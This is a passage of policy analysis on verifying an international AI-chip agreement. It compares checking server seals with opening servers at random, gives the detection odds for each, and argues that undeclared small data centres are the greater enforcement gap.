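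The case for opening some servers is strongest when the host might have defeated the seal. In the earlier example, 373 seal checks give a 76 per cent chance of catching the host. At ten minutes each, they take one inspector about eight working days. Checking the other 9,627 seals would take about 200 more working days and raise the chance to 80 per cent. If the inspectors instead opened 100 servers at random, spent half a day on each, and found half of the alterations they encountered, the work would take 50 days and raise the chance to about 85 per cent, because examining the contents doesn't depend on the seal.

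The comparison reverses if alterations are hard to find. If a re-inspection detects only one in ten alterations, opening 100 servers raises the chance of detection to only 78 per cent. The chance may be even lower for a well-hidden implant. Inspectors therefore gain most from opening servers when they know what they are looking for, such as a missing accelerator, an added circuit board or a device fitted to the memory.

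Beyond some point, extra checks of either kind would push a dishonest host towards undeclared servers. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden servers are where an agreement is most likely to become unenforceable as dangerous AI needs fewer chips. They report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, so some of the other 4.5 million could be at hidden sites. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A government that suspects its rival has a hidden site would do better to spend its next million dollars looking for it than checking more seals at declared sites.
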